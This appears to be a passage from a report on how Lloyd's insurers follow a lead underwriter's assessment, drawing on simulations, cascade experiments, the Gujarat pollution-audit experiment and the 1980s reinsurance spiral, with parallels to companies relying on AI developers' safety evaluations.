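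The simulation's assumptions strongly favour diversity, because the four models are equally good and each underestimates a different region. Real catastrophe models may rely on the same historical records and miss the same risks. A less common model may also be worse than the one a company already uses. Heinrich and colleagues suggest that some diversity could be worth having even then, but they tested only models of equal quality.

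They also did not test insurers that each use several models. If every insurer averaged the same four models, they would all still share an error, though probably a smaller one. Using several models within each firm is therefore a different remedy from using different models across firms, and a market could have either without the other.

Heinrich and colleagues say their results come from "an entirely hypothetical world". For instance, real insurers in trouble are often taken over before they go bankrupt. In the 2019 preprint, they acknowledge that the insurer MS Amlin fully funded the work. The direction of the result is believable because it follows from simple arithmetic, but the 63% drop in large failures depends on the chosen settings and isn't a forecast for any real market.

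### When insurers share a wrong price

None of the three simulations varies both the sharing of losses and the sharing of errors, but a calculation can show how the two interact. Suppose ten insurers cover 1,000 ships worth £10 million each. Every ship has a 5% chance of sinking in a given year, independently of the others. The insurers all rely on the same assessment, which estimates the chance at 4%, so they charge £400,000 a ship when the expected loss is £500,000. In one version each insurer covers 100 ships alone, and in the other each covers a tenth of the loss on every ship.

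| In a given year | Each insures 100 ships alone | Each takes a tenth of every ship |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per insurer | £10 million | £10 million |
| Chance that a particular insurer loses money | 56% | 92% |
| Chance that it loses £40 million or more | 13% | Less than 0.01% |
| Chance that all ten lose money | 0.3% | 92% |

Sharing the ships almost eliminates the very large losses, which is why the simulated lead-follow markets had so few bankruptcies. It doesn't change the average loss of £10 million, because that comes from the wrong price. Sharing also makes the insurers' results depend less on luck, so they lose money much more consistently, and all in the same years.

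That reliability helps, because insurers who lose money together nearly every year will soon suspect that their prices are wrong. The insurers in the simulation by Olmez and colleagues correct their prices in much this way. But this correction works only for losses that happen often. If the assessment is wrong about a once-in-a-century disaster, the insurers may make steady profits for decades before they find out.

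Since AI deployers don't split their losses, they are closer to the insurers in the simulation by Heinrich and colleagues than to followers at Lloyd's. The low bankruptcy rates in the simulated lead-follow markets are therefore no reason to think deployers can safely rely on one developer.

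## Controlled experiments on following and on auditors

The simulated insurers followed programmed rules, and the people in cascade theory reason without mistakes. Economists have also put real people in similar situations since the 1990s, and on average the participants copied others less often than they should have. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India instead examined how much an assessor's report depends on who chooses, pays and checks the assessor.

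### Guessing the urn

The standard laboratory test comes from Anderson and Holt (1997), *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. The experimenters secretly picked one of two urns and privately showed each participant one ball drawn from it. Participants then took turns announcing which urn they thought it was, knowing the earlier guesses but not the earlier draws. They earned money for a correct guess.

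Suppose urn A contains two light balls and one dark, and urn B contains one light and two dark. If the first two people guess A, the third should guess A too, even if she draws a dark ball. The third insurer in the earlier cascade example likewise followed the first two despite a bad result from its own check.

In Anderson and Holt's experiment, a cascade formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses justified one. People can evidently work out when to follow others, at least in a simple task with known odds.

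Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added a version that rewarded people for conforming to others. They too saw substantial cascades. The added version resembles the position of a manager who wants to look competent, since the manager benefits from agreeing with colleagues whether or not they are right.

### Paying for a private signal

Participants in the urn experiment get their private information for free. Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, charged a small fee for it. In theory only the first person should pay, but participants bought the information too often.

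Buying a signal makes sense for someone who doubts that the first person chose carefully. Suppose signals are right two-thirds of the time, but the first person has a 30% chance of mistakenly guessing against hers. Her guess is then right only 57% of the time. Buying a signal would raise the second person's chance of being right from 57% to 67%, so he should pay up to 10% of the prize for it.

Kübler and Weizsäcker also estimated how many steps ahead people reason. To judge the third person's guess, the fourth has to work out what the third inferred from the second, who was making an inference about the first. Participants managed only short chains of this kind, and their inferences became noisier with each step. This could lead people to ignore others because they think the others are guessing at random, or to trust them too much because they mistake copies for independent checks. The excess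 buying suggests that distrust was the more common mistake in this experiment.

### Do people follow when it pays?

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 cascade experiments and found that when following others was the better choice, people stuck with their own signal most of the time. The average person went against their signal only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would have done so as soon as it was more likely to be wrong than right.

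In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found that its method exaggerated the problem. Weizsäcker had calculated the benefit of following partly from the signals that happened to come up, although participants knew the true odds. This could count a reasonable choice as a mistake, like saying that someone who called tails on every flip of a fair coin misjudged it because seven of ten flips landed heads.

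The method was tested on simulated players who made mistakes but judged the odds correctly. When the players were fairly error-prone, it estimated that they would follow only if their own signal had at least a 66% chance of being wrong, when the correct figure was 50%.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then used the true odds to analyse a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people.

| | Weizsäcker's estimate | Corrected estimate |
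|---|---|---|
| How often people followed when following was better | 44% | 60% |
| Chance that their own signal was wrong at which they switched | 68% | 61% |

When their own signal was the better guide, people made the right choice 92% of the time. So the bias remains after the correction, but it is smaller. It also cost participants fairly little. In the situations where they should have followed, they earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned them. That figure slightly overstates how well they chose, because even bad choices win some of the time. If following is right 60% of the time, a person who never follows is still right 40% of the time and earns two-thirds of the maximum.

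Practice may reduce the bias further. In another experiment by the same three researchers, people made almost 20,000 decisions across many different situations, and their tendency to favour their own signal almost disappeared.

### Do people herd by nature?

These results are evidence against a general instinct to herd, which would make people abandon their own signals too early. The average participant held on to their own signal too long. This mistake also helps the people who come later, as in the earlier insurance example, where cascades went wrong less often if insurers broke ties with their own check instead of a coin flip.

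However, the usual experiment is poorly suited to detecting herd instincts, because following is normally the right choice after the first few turns, so a person who copies out of habit looks rational. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) make this criticism in *Lone wolf or herd animal?* and list several newer experiments in which it was possible to follow too much and people did so.

Their own experiment made both mistakes possible. Participants in groups of nine each got a private signal that was right 70% of the time, and guessed which of two states was true. The state could then change before a second guess, for which participants chose between getting a new private signal and seeing the others' first guesses.

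The better choice depends on how likely the state is to stay the same. If everyone goes by their signal, the majority of nine first guesses is right 90.1% of the time. With a 90% chance that nothing has changed, following that majority gives the right answer 82% of the time:

0.9 × 0.901 + 0.1 × 0.099 = 0.821

The old majority is more accurate than a fresh signal only when the chance that nothing has changed is above about 75%. At 60%, the old majority is right 58% of the time, so the fresh signal is better.

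Just over 63% of participants picked the better source in more than three-quarters of their decisions. About 19% mostly chose the private signal even when it was worse, and about 17% mostly chose the others' guesses. Duffy and colleagues caution that some of these people may simply have made errors. Still, the experiment suggests that a minority of people do tend to follow others, and that averaging across participants can hide two opposite tendencies.

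The break-even calculation is also useful outside the laboratory. A deployer that chooses an AI model because other companies had no trouble with the previous version is relying on old guesses about something that may have changed. The more the new version differs, the more the deployer's own small test is worth compared with the other companies' experience.

### Traders and students

Most of this evidence comes from people with no professional experience of such decisions. Alevy, Haigh and List (2007), in *Information Cascades*, compared students with professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange, across more than 1,500 individual decisions. The professionals judged the quality of public signals better, so their cascades followed a quite different pattern. Students also reacted more strongly to possible losses than to equal gains, while the professionals behaved the same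 in both cases.

A following insurer needs to be skilled at judging public signals. An acceptance from an underwriter who examined the ship is better evidence than one from an underwriter who copied the lead, although both look alike on the slip. If people learn to notice the difference through experience with markets, London followers may do better than students.

But traders might also differ from students in ways unrelated to their work, and researchers can't randomly assign people to trading careers. These traders also didn't have to price a ship or an unfamiliar technology. Their advantage may be smaller when they have less experience, like an official buying an AI system for the first time.

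### What the laboratory leaves out

A deployer faces a harder problem than these participants, who knew how often signals were right. It doesn't know how often a developer's tests miss a dangerous flaw, or how likely its own tests would be to find one. The sums at stake in a laboratory are also small. Larger stakes might make a company more careful, but might also give its staff more reason to protect themselves by agreeing with everyone else.

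The most important feature of these experiments is that participants received private signals for free. People who overvalue their own information can protect a group from a bad cascade, but a deployer that never tests the model has no information of its own to overvalue. The finding that people overvalue private signals therefore doesn't show that deployers will resist a developer's mistaken evaluation.

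Experiments that charge for information come closer to the deployer's decision, and their results are mildly encouraging. Besides the excess buying that Kübler and Weizsäcker observed, *Product Testing in Markets for Experience Goods* (Spitzer, Huck and Tyran, 2026) provides evidence from markets for products whose quality buyers discover only by using them. Participants could pay for a noisy test of quality before deciding whether to buy. In theory, cheap tests should make the market more efficient and expensive ones should have no effect. In the experiment, the cheap tests helped less than expected, but the expensive ones helped too.

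Some buyers may therefore pay for checks that, according to theory, they should skip. But these participants were offered a ready-made test at a stated price. A deployer often has to design a test, find people who can run it, and then interpret the result, all of which is easy to put off.

### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

The signals in the cascade experiments are sometimes wrong, but nobody has a motive to distort them, whereas an assessor with a commercial interest in the result may. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when that motive is weaker.

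The Indian state of Gujarat has required audits of highly polluting industrial plants since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about $480 for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

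The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment that covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, the experiment changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
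3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not when they would happen.
4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old system. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' findings in both groups.

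| Share of pollution readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system thus removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors had tended to report readings that passed without looking suspiciously good. For suspended particles, a form of air pollution, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the back-checks were in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

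About 30% of plants submitted no audit report in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted the results to represent all the plants, the drop in false reports was 19 percentage points instead of 23. Missing reports are unlikely to explain a drop this large.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network to which the four researchers belong, puts the reduction at 28%. This result is less certain than the one on reporting because almost all the improvement was in water pollution, and a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

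The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up had mostly been far above it. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% above the limit. Honest audits probably reduced pollution only because the regulator was ready to act on them.

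### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't settle this, because every plant under the new system got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still report whatever the plant wanted. With back-checks alone, plants could still look for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the measurements would still have a reason to invent them.

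The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while plants under the old system had no such jump. This suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, but it isn't experimental proof, since something else could have changed for the new-system plants at the same time.

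The evidence for the back-checks is weaker. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at an old-system plant reported more accurately at other such plants, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too. No comparable evidence separates the effect of random assignment from that of payment out of the central fund.

The new system changed what auditors reported, and the researchers could rule out that it merely attracted better auditors. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. Extra income can't explain this either, because the firms could have spent it on better work at all their plants.

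An outside tester whom an AI developer selects and pays has some of the same incentives as an auditor under the old system. But we can't infer how much AI testers slant their reports from the size of the effect in Gujarat. The old audit market was unusually bad, and back-checks were possible because two teams could measure the same chemicals with the same equipment, whereas two teams looking for dangerous behaviour in an AI model may honestly disagree about what to test and what counts as a failure.

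Gujarat's regulator adopted much of the new system. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, the regulator's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, and the changes took effect in January 2015. J-PAL adds that software now makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the benefits could shrink over time if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

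## How followers at Lloyd's use the lead's assessment

Most participants in the cascade experiments were given their private signal. An underwriter who follows at Lloyd's has to produce one by reading the broker's file and working out a price, and may decide that the lead has already done this well enough. It is hard to find out how often that happens. Gesmann and Moore point out in *To lead, or to follow* that no public database shows who leads and who follows. Most of the evidence therefore comes from what people in the market say about themselves.

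The main recent source is a study of leading and following that the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) published in February 2026. The LMA, which represents Lloyd's managing agents, commissioned it from Oxbow Partners, a consultancy that works only for the insurance industry. Between October and December 2025, Oxbow interviewed 41 people: 23 from insurers, 15 from brokers and three from elsewhere. Fifteen of the 41 were chief executives, and 11 were chief underwriting officers or active underwriters. Oxbow also received 60 survey responses, 49 from insurers and 11 from brokers.

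Both organisations have an interest in the subject. The LMA represents the insurers, and the study ends with a call for each insurer to review where it can really lead, which is the kind of work a strategy consultancy sells. Several of the findings are unflattering to the LMA's members, though, which makes them more believable. The sample is a bigger problem, because the respondents chose to take part, and even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either side of a figure such as 65%.

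### Who thinks they lead

Respondents said that they lead 43% of their premium on average. They described another 25% as "influential" following, in which a respected follower helps to shape the terms, and 25% as "capacity" following, in which the insurer just supplies money and the broker could easily replace it. (These add up to only 93%, possibly because they are medians.)

A rough check suggests that 43% is high. If every contract had one lead, the share of premium that the whole market writes as lead would equal the lead's average line, which was 24% in the ship example. To reach 43%, leads would need much larger lines, or some risks would need more than one lead. Some risks do have more than one, because brokers can split a large risk into layers, each with its own lead. For example, one group of insurers pays the first £50 million of a loss and another pays what comes above that. A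 risk that a broker places mostly abroad can also have a separate lead for the part that comes to Lloyd's.

Oxbow calls many of these insurers "capacity leads", meaning that they are at the top of a slip but do little to shape the price or terms. Judging by the interviews, they often overestimate their own influence. Some interviewees also called the influential follower a myth that protects underwriters' pride. Brokers said they may want a reputable follower that could take over as lead if necessary, but that this gives the follower no say over the price.

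A follower that sees a well-known insurer at the top of the slip may assume that a specialist examined the risk and set the price. But if that insurer is a capacity lead, it may largely have accepted terms that somebody else worked out, in which case the follower is relying on that other party's assessment secondhand.

### How closely followers look

In 1810 the broker James Barnes told a parliamentary committee that some underwriters at Lloyd's always knew a particular kind of risk well, and that others would follow once they saw such a person begin a policy. The LMA's interviewees described a similar habit. Followers usually rely on the lead for the policy's wording, the structure of the cover and the handling of claims. Those who see themselves as leads or influential followers generally assess and price the risk themselves. Capacity followers may do much less if they trust the insurers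 at the top.

Followers' trust in the lead rests mostly on reputation and market gossip. Only a few insurers judge leads by set criteria, such as their past results and how much those results depended on one talented underwriter who might leave. So a follower that trusts the lead may skip its own assessment of the ship without having properly assessed the lead. A deployer that picks an AI model because its developer has a good reputation is in the same position.

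Some followers have already priced the risk themselves. A "losing lead" is an insurer that assessed the risk and quoted for it but did not win the lead position. It may then follow on the same slip. If it lost because its quote was too high, it is knowingly accepting a lower price than it first asked for. That may be a mistake, but it is a different one from following without assessing the risk.

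Two other findings suggest that followers do more than copy. Many have costs similar to those of leads, and when Oxbow asked about paying leads a fee in ordinary placements, followers struggled to name any work they could then stop doing. Neither finding proves that followers spend the money on pricing. Each insurer also has to screen clients against sanctions lists, enter data and check contracts, and a follower could do all of that carefully without checking whether £1 million was the right premium.

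The study is least consistent on whether followers want to hand over more. Every interviewee rejected fully outsourcing risk assessment. In the survey, however, Oxbow listed eight tasks and asked how likely a lead could be to perform each for followers. More than half of respondents answered somewhat or very likely for seven of the eight, with claims handling highest at 79%. Underwriting assessment and pricing were both on the list, so at least one of them had a majority.

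These answers can be reconciled. The survey asked what a lead could do, not what respondents wanted it to do, and someone might leave pricing to the lead but still keep a final check. About a fifth of the respondents were brokers, who don't bear the losses. The interview setting may also matter. The LMA's glossary notes that people use "blind follow" as a criticism, and regulators disapprove of it, so a chief executive is unlikely to admit to it. If underwriters overstate how often they lead, they may also exaggerate the checks they make when they follow.

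### Four ways of following

A follower that considers each slip separately can still examine any of them closely. In other arrangements, the follower agrees in advance to take a share of business it hasn't seen.

| Form of following | Who prices each risk | What the follower decides |
|---|---|---|
| Case by case | The lead, though the follower may calculate its own price too | Whether to join, and how large a line to take |
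| Consortium | The consortium's lead | Which lead to back, and within what limits |
| Broker facility | Usually the lead on each slip | Which broker's business to back, and on what conditions |
| Algorithmic following | The lead, though some programs may calculate a price too | The rules that the program applies |

#### Consortia

In a consortium, several insurers authorise one lead to accept risks for all of them within agreed limits. The lead assesses and prices the risks and carries out the compliance checks, and the members pay it a fee. The members still manage their own total exposure and set aside their own reserves for claims, but they judge the price mostly by judging the lead. Most members are syndicates that only follow, or specialist teams that invest in whole portfolios of risks.

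In the LMA study, consortia led by underwriters accounted for 3% of Lloyd's premium in 2017 and 7% in 2024. The LMA (2026) gave 4% for 2017 in its press release, so the share either slightly more than doubled or not quite doubled.

The fee gives the lead an income that doesn't depend on claims. Suppose a lead takes 20% of a £1 million premium for itself and 30% for its consortium, whose members pay it 5% of their premium. (The fee is invented.) If the expected claims and costs are £1.05 million, the premium is £50,000 too low. The lead's own share of that expected loss is £10,000, but it collects £15,000 in fees, so it expects to come out £5,000 ahead. The members expect to lose £15,000 on the risk and pay another £15,000 in fees. Members would leave a lead that did this often once they noticed, and consortia usually give them up-to-date data. Still, the lead's share of the loss is weaker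 reassurance in a consortium than on an ordinary slip.

#### Broker facilities

In a broker facility, a group of insurers agrees in advance to take a percentage of a broker's business, sometimes across many kinds of insurance. An ordinary lead usually prices each ship or building first, so nobody in the facility needs to. The facility's own lead decides which risks qualify, which leads the facility will follow and how good the broker's data must be. The followers judge the portfolio as a whole, often by its past results.

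That works only if the facility gets a representative sample of the business. Suppose half of a broker's risks produce claims worth 50% of the premium and the other half 70%, so the average is 60%. If the facility gets 10% of every risk, its own average is also 60%. If other insurers compete for the better half, and the facility gets only 5% of those risks but still 10% of the worse ones, its average rises to 63.3%, even though every lead priced as well as before. Insurers use the term "indexation" for how closely the facility's share matches the broker's whole business. Lloyd's *Delegated Underwriting Guidance* warns that poor indexation can expose followers to this kind of adverse selection, and that poor results in one part of a large portfolio can go unnoticed.

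#### Algorithms

According to the LMA's *The Growth of Enhanced Underwriting in the Lloyd's Market* (2025), insurers such as Ki have fully automated their decisions on risks. Lloyd's describes a range of algorithms for following, from simple rules to advanced models, and followers' dependence on the lead varies just as widely. One program might accept any slip with a lead from an approved list, without anyone reconsidering whether to trust that lead. Another might calculate its own price and refuse the slip when the lead's price is too low, and it may check more slips than a busy human would. If an outside company runs the program, the follower depends on that company as well as on the lead.

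Automation could also make followers resemble one another. If several insurers use the same past results to choose their approved leads, they will tend to back the same leads and drop them at the same time. None of these sources measures whether this is happening.

Insurance Insider's *Smart-follow growth could squeeze traditional follow* reported the LMA's estimate that these newer methods accounted for around $5 billion of business, or 7% of Lloyd's premium, and could grow by 20% or more. Some of that business runs through consortia, so adding this 7% to the other 7% would count that part twice.

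Followers face strong pressure to keep their costs low. Some brokers expect capacity followers to charge less than the lead in future, which would leave followers less money for assessment, and some chief underwriting officers expect to write all follow lines digitally or by algorithm. Lloyd's chief of market performance told the market in a presentation that pure follow models would struggle as facilities grow (Turk, 2025).

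### One price, whatever the follower thinks

Even a follower that calculates its own price usually can't charge it, because premiums on a slip almost always end up aligned. The European Commission's 2007 inquiry also examined "best terms" clauses, which guarantee an insurer terms at least as good as those any other insurer gets on the same risk.

A best terms clause can make it expensive for a client to accept a dissenting insurer's price, even though the clause appears to protect followers. For example, a client may have placed 80% of a risk at a price of £1 million for the whole, while the only insurer willing to take the last 20% wants £1.1 million for the whole. If that insurer alone gets the higher price, the client pays an extra £20,000. If all the other insurers have best terms clauses, they get the higher price too, and the client pays an extra £100,000. The client then has five times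 as much financial reason to find a more optimistic insurer for the last 20%.

A single price has a similar effect, even without a clause. Underwriters who think the price is too low decline or take a small line, and those who think it is generous ask for a larger one, so the finished slip over-represents underwriters who are optimistic about the risk.

Competition authorities instead asked whether alignment or brokers' conduct made clients pay too much. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority finished its *Wholesale Insurance Broker Market Study* in 2019 without finding enough harm to competition to justify intrusive remedies. A competitive price can still be too low for the risk, so this finding gives a follower little assurance that the lead's price is adequate.

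Some slips, known in the market as "verticalised", carry several prices. They are common in aviation, where a follower may receive more or less than the lead's price. As cascade theory would predict, a follower that insists on 10% more reveals much more about its view of the risk than one that just accepts or refuses. Several large brokers told Oxbow that they expect more separately priced lines as placement becomes digital, but they had in mind discounts for followers, which may only mean that the follower spent less on checking.

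The management researchers Paula Jarzabkowski, Rebecca Bednarek and Paul Spee observed reinsurance underwriters at work for *Making a Market for Acts of God* (2015). Typically, several reinsurers analyse a deal and quote for it, the deal goes ahead at one price, and each reinsurer decides how much to take. So reinsurers who accept the same price may have assessed the deal separately. Observation is better evidence of this than interviews, because it's harder for underwriters to claim an analysis they didn't do when a researcher is watching. But reinsurance is only part of the London market, and a follower with 5% of a small property risk may behave quite differently from a reinsurer deciding on a major deal.

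### What supervisors require

Supervisors expect followers to have their own view of a risk, though they mostly express this as a duty to control the business. Lloyd's *Principle 1* says every syndicate should have an effective way to work out a sustainable price and judge whether the market's price is adequate. Lloyd's does not expect a "massive difference" in how it assesses leads and followers, but it may consider how much a syndicate follows.

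The *Delegated Underwriting Guidance* is more specific about facilities and algorithms. Followers should vet leads at the start, assess how far they depend on them, and keep reviewing both. In facilities that track a broker's portfolio, they should examine the lead's method and challenge it where appropriate. The managing agent remains accountable for the results however much it delegates or automates. But the guidance adds no new requirements, and Lloyd's describes it as a framework for judgement.

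The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of UK insurers, set out its 2026 priorities in a January letter to chief executives, *Insurance Supervision* (Truran and Khan, 2026). It warned that prices were weakening, particularly in parts of the London market, and said boards must maintain underwriting discipline. It expects more insurers to delegate underwriting, which could lead to inadequate pricing without proper oversight, and it found that insurers' reasons for delegating weren't always clear. It also said insurers should know how they would get out of an unprofitable arrangement. The letter contains no separate rule for followers on a slip.

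Lloyd's oversees the largest facilities most closely. It monitors their indexation and requires followers to report them as a separate class of business, so that poor results aren't hidden in a larger total.

All this probably makes blind following rarer, since a syndicate with no pricing process would have trouble explaining itself. But a supervisor can less easily tell whether the process ever changes a decision. An underwriter can decide to follow, then run the pricing model and adjust the assumptions until the result is close to the lead's price, so the view recorded as independent had no chance of differing much from the lead's. Two insurers can also form their own views using the same catastrophe model, and in the simulation, firms that shared a model tended to fail together.

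The LMA found some appetite among the survey's respondents for handing more underwriting and pricing to leads, but said that regulation makes this very difficult. Some leads also feared that a fee from followers would look like payment for a service, and that the followers might then sue over a bad price. An ordinary lead would apparently prefer followers to rely on its price at their own risk.

### Fewer leads, and more people behind each one

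Most respondents (65%) expect the number of leads to fall over the next five to ten years, and 42% expect it to fall over the next two to three. They cite mergers and the rising cost of the specialists and claims staff that a good lead needs. Lloyd's has already shrunk from about 430 syndicates in 1980 to just over 100.

The forecast is only an opinion, and people in the market disagree about it. LMA's *The role of the lead underwriter* (2026) reports that panellists at the study's launch thought falling prices might increase the number of leads, because insurers compete harder for business. They agreed that the pressure on followers was more immediate.

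Interviewees also disagreed about how many leads a market needs. Some said 10 to 15 for each specialised type of insurance, while several brokers thought three to five competing quotes would usually be enough, as long as insurers outside Lloyd's were also available. Having fewer leads weakens the winner's curse. In the earlier example, where the true cost was 100, the lowest of three quotes would average 91.5, compared with 84.6 for the lowest of ten, so the followers would inherit a smaller error. But each lead would then price a larger share of the market. If one of them misunderstood a new danger, the mistake would affect more slips, and fewer rivals would be able to notice it.

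The LMA considered whether Lloyd's should formally accredit leads. Almost all interviewees opposed it, partly because accreditation could protect established leads from newcomers, and partly because an insurer's experts can leave mid-year. Followers might also scrutinise an accredited lead less, although the LMA doesn't list this among the risks.

### Why a wrong price is hard to see

None of this evidence shows whether followers accept prices that are too low. Interviews can show that a follower checks lightly, but the lead it trusts may have priced the risk correctly. Another follower may analyse every slip for days and still accept too low a price because the broker has plenty of other insurers to ask.

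Gesmann and Moore argue that followers can do better than some leads by choosing whom to follow. They had no records of who followed whom, so they tested the idea on the shares of more than 40 listed insurers that trade at Lloyd's, or whose groups do. The companies' relative performance was fairly consistent over 15 years, and buying the better ones when their shares were cheap would have beaten the average. This is some evidence that good insurers tend to stay good. But buying shares in an insurer is very different from insuring 12% of a ship at the price that insurer sets, and Gesmann and Moore may have a commercial interest in the argument because they founded a company that analyses insurers' performance.

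Loss records would be better evidence, but they take a long time to accumulate. In the earlier example, 5% of the ships sink each year but the lead prices them as if 4% did. It takes about 1,900 ship-years of records for that gap to reach twice its standard error, a common minimum for ruling out chance. A large fleet supplies that in a year or two. If a disaster strikes a whole region once every 100 years on average, and the lead prices it as once every 125, the same test would need about 9,900 years of records, because the disaster hits all the policies at once and each year counts as only one observation.

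Even when a price is clearly too low, following the lead may not be the cause. Turk's presentation described casualty rates, the prices for liability insurance, as "probably insufficient". Insurers might accept those rates because they trusted the lead, or because they made their own assessment and preferred low premiums to losing the business.

An insurer could test whether its underwriters ignore their own information when they follow a lead by asking them to price a random sample of slips before they learn the lead's price. If their prices were close to the lead's, they would have lost little by following. If their prices were often much higher and they accepted the lead's price anyway, they would have had information they weren't using.

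## The London reinsurance losses and the Boeing 737 MAX

After a large failure, investigators sometimes reconstruct how so many people accepted a bad assessment. They did so after Lloyd's lost about £8 billion between 1988 and 1992, and after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Deference was one of many causes in both cases.

### How a loss went round in circles

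Much of the reinsurance sold in London in the 1980s was "excess of loss", in which the reinsurer pays the part of a loss above an agreed amount, up to a limit. Reinsurers bought the same kind of cover for themselves, mostly from other London reinsurers. Some ended up reinsuring their own reinsurers, according to Bell's doctoral thesis in law, *The London Market Excess of Loss Spiral* (2014). They generally couldn't tell, because each contract covered a whole portfolio instead of a single ship or oil rig.

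Suppose three reinsurers, A, B and C, each pay the first £10 million of their losses from any one event. For losses above that, A buys cover from B, B from C, and C from A. A and C have £200 million of cover each, and B has £100 million. (These figures are invented.) An oil rig explodes, and A receives a claim for £60 million.

1. A keeps £10 million and claims £50 million from B.
2. B keeps £10 million and claims £40 million from C.
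3. C keeps £10 million and claims £30 million from A.
4. A has already paid its £10 million for this event, so it passes the whole £30 million to B, which passes it to C, which passes it back to A.

The £30 million keeps going round until somebody's cover runs out, and B's runs out first.

| £ million | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims received | 150 | 140 | 100 |
| Recovered from its reinsurer | 140 | 100 | 90 |
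| Loss it bears | 10 | 40 | 10 |

The claims add up to £390 million, although the rig cost only £60 million. B expected to lose £10 million but loses £40 million, even though it had bought more cover than the rig was worth. If C had bought its cover from an outsider, the £30 million would have left the circle. If B had bought £200 million of cover like the others, A would have run out of cover instead and borne the £40 million, after claims totalling £630 million.

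The real spiral was similar but much larger. In 1988 an explosion destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Bell reports that an insured loss of about $1.4 billion led to 43,000 claims, worth perhaps $15 billion in total, on 11,500 reinsurance contracts.

### Cheap cover at the top

Reinsurers sold this cover in layers. Higher layers were cheaper because fewer losses should reach them, and underwriters often priced each layer as a percentage of the one below. That rule fails in a spiral because claims grow until they reach the top layers too. In the example, a £60 million loss would reach a layer covering A's claims between £100 million and £150 million.

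Lloyd's commissioned Sir David Walker to chair an inquiry into the spiral, which reported in 1992. His committee found that premiums of 2% were not uncommon on the higher layers, so an underwriter might receive £1 million for an exposure of £50 million. Underwriters at the time expected about five major catastrophes every 25 years. If each had used up the layer, the expected loss would have been £10 million a year, ten times the premium. By 1991 prices were 1,000% higher than in 1988, though partly because reinsurers had left the market.

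The spiral also hid the mistake for years. Bell compares two reinsurers after Hurricane Alicia in 1983. One outside the spiral knew 82% of its loss within about four months, while a leading reinsurer inside it had a loss that grew to 40 times the initial figure by the end of 1987. Premiums came in before most of the claims, so the business looked profitable.

A run of storms and industrial disasters between 1987 and 1990 then exposed the problem. Lloyd's lost £549 million on its 1988 business, £1.86 billion on 1989, £2.32 billion on 1990, £2.05 billion on 1991 and £1.19 billion on 1992. The two main causes were the spiral and claims on old policies for asbestos and pollution. Of the 87 syndicates that Walker's committee counted as active in this kind of reinsurance, 14 bore more than four-fifths of the £1.17 billion in spiral losses for 1989.

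### How much did following matter?

The historian Robin Pearson (2019), in *Delusions of competence*, partly blames the lead-and-follow system. Pearson argues that following the rate set by a recognised lead reinforced herding, overconfidence and optimism, which made underwriters more likely to ignore catastrophes they hadn't imagined. Pearson's *Delusions of Competence* (2022), a book on the same crisis, uses "herding" to mean the desire to avoid being an outlier. Herding in this sense is closer to the behaviour of the managers who copy others to protect their reputations than to an information cascade.

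Some independent evidence supports this. In a later case, an English court found that many people in this market admired and followed those who presented themselves as leaders. The underwriter John Emney estimated in 1989 that the market for risks other than shipping and aviation had about half a dozen leading syndicates and a similar number of leading companies, so prices set by a few people could have spread widely.

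But a spiral doesn't need a lead underwriter. In the example, the loss still circulates among A, B and C, though none of them follows anyone. Underwriters could also reach the same wrong price without copying it, because they used the same rule for pricing layers, so a follower that carefully repeated the lead's calculation would have repeated the error.

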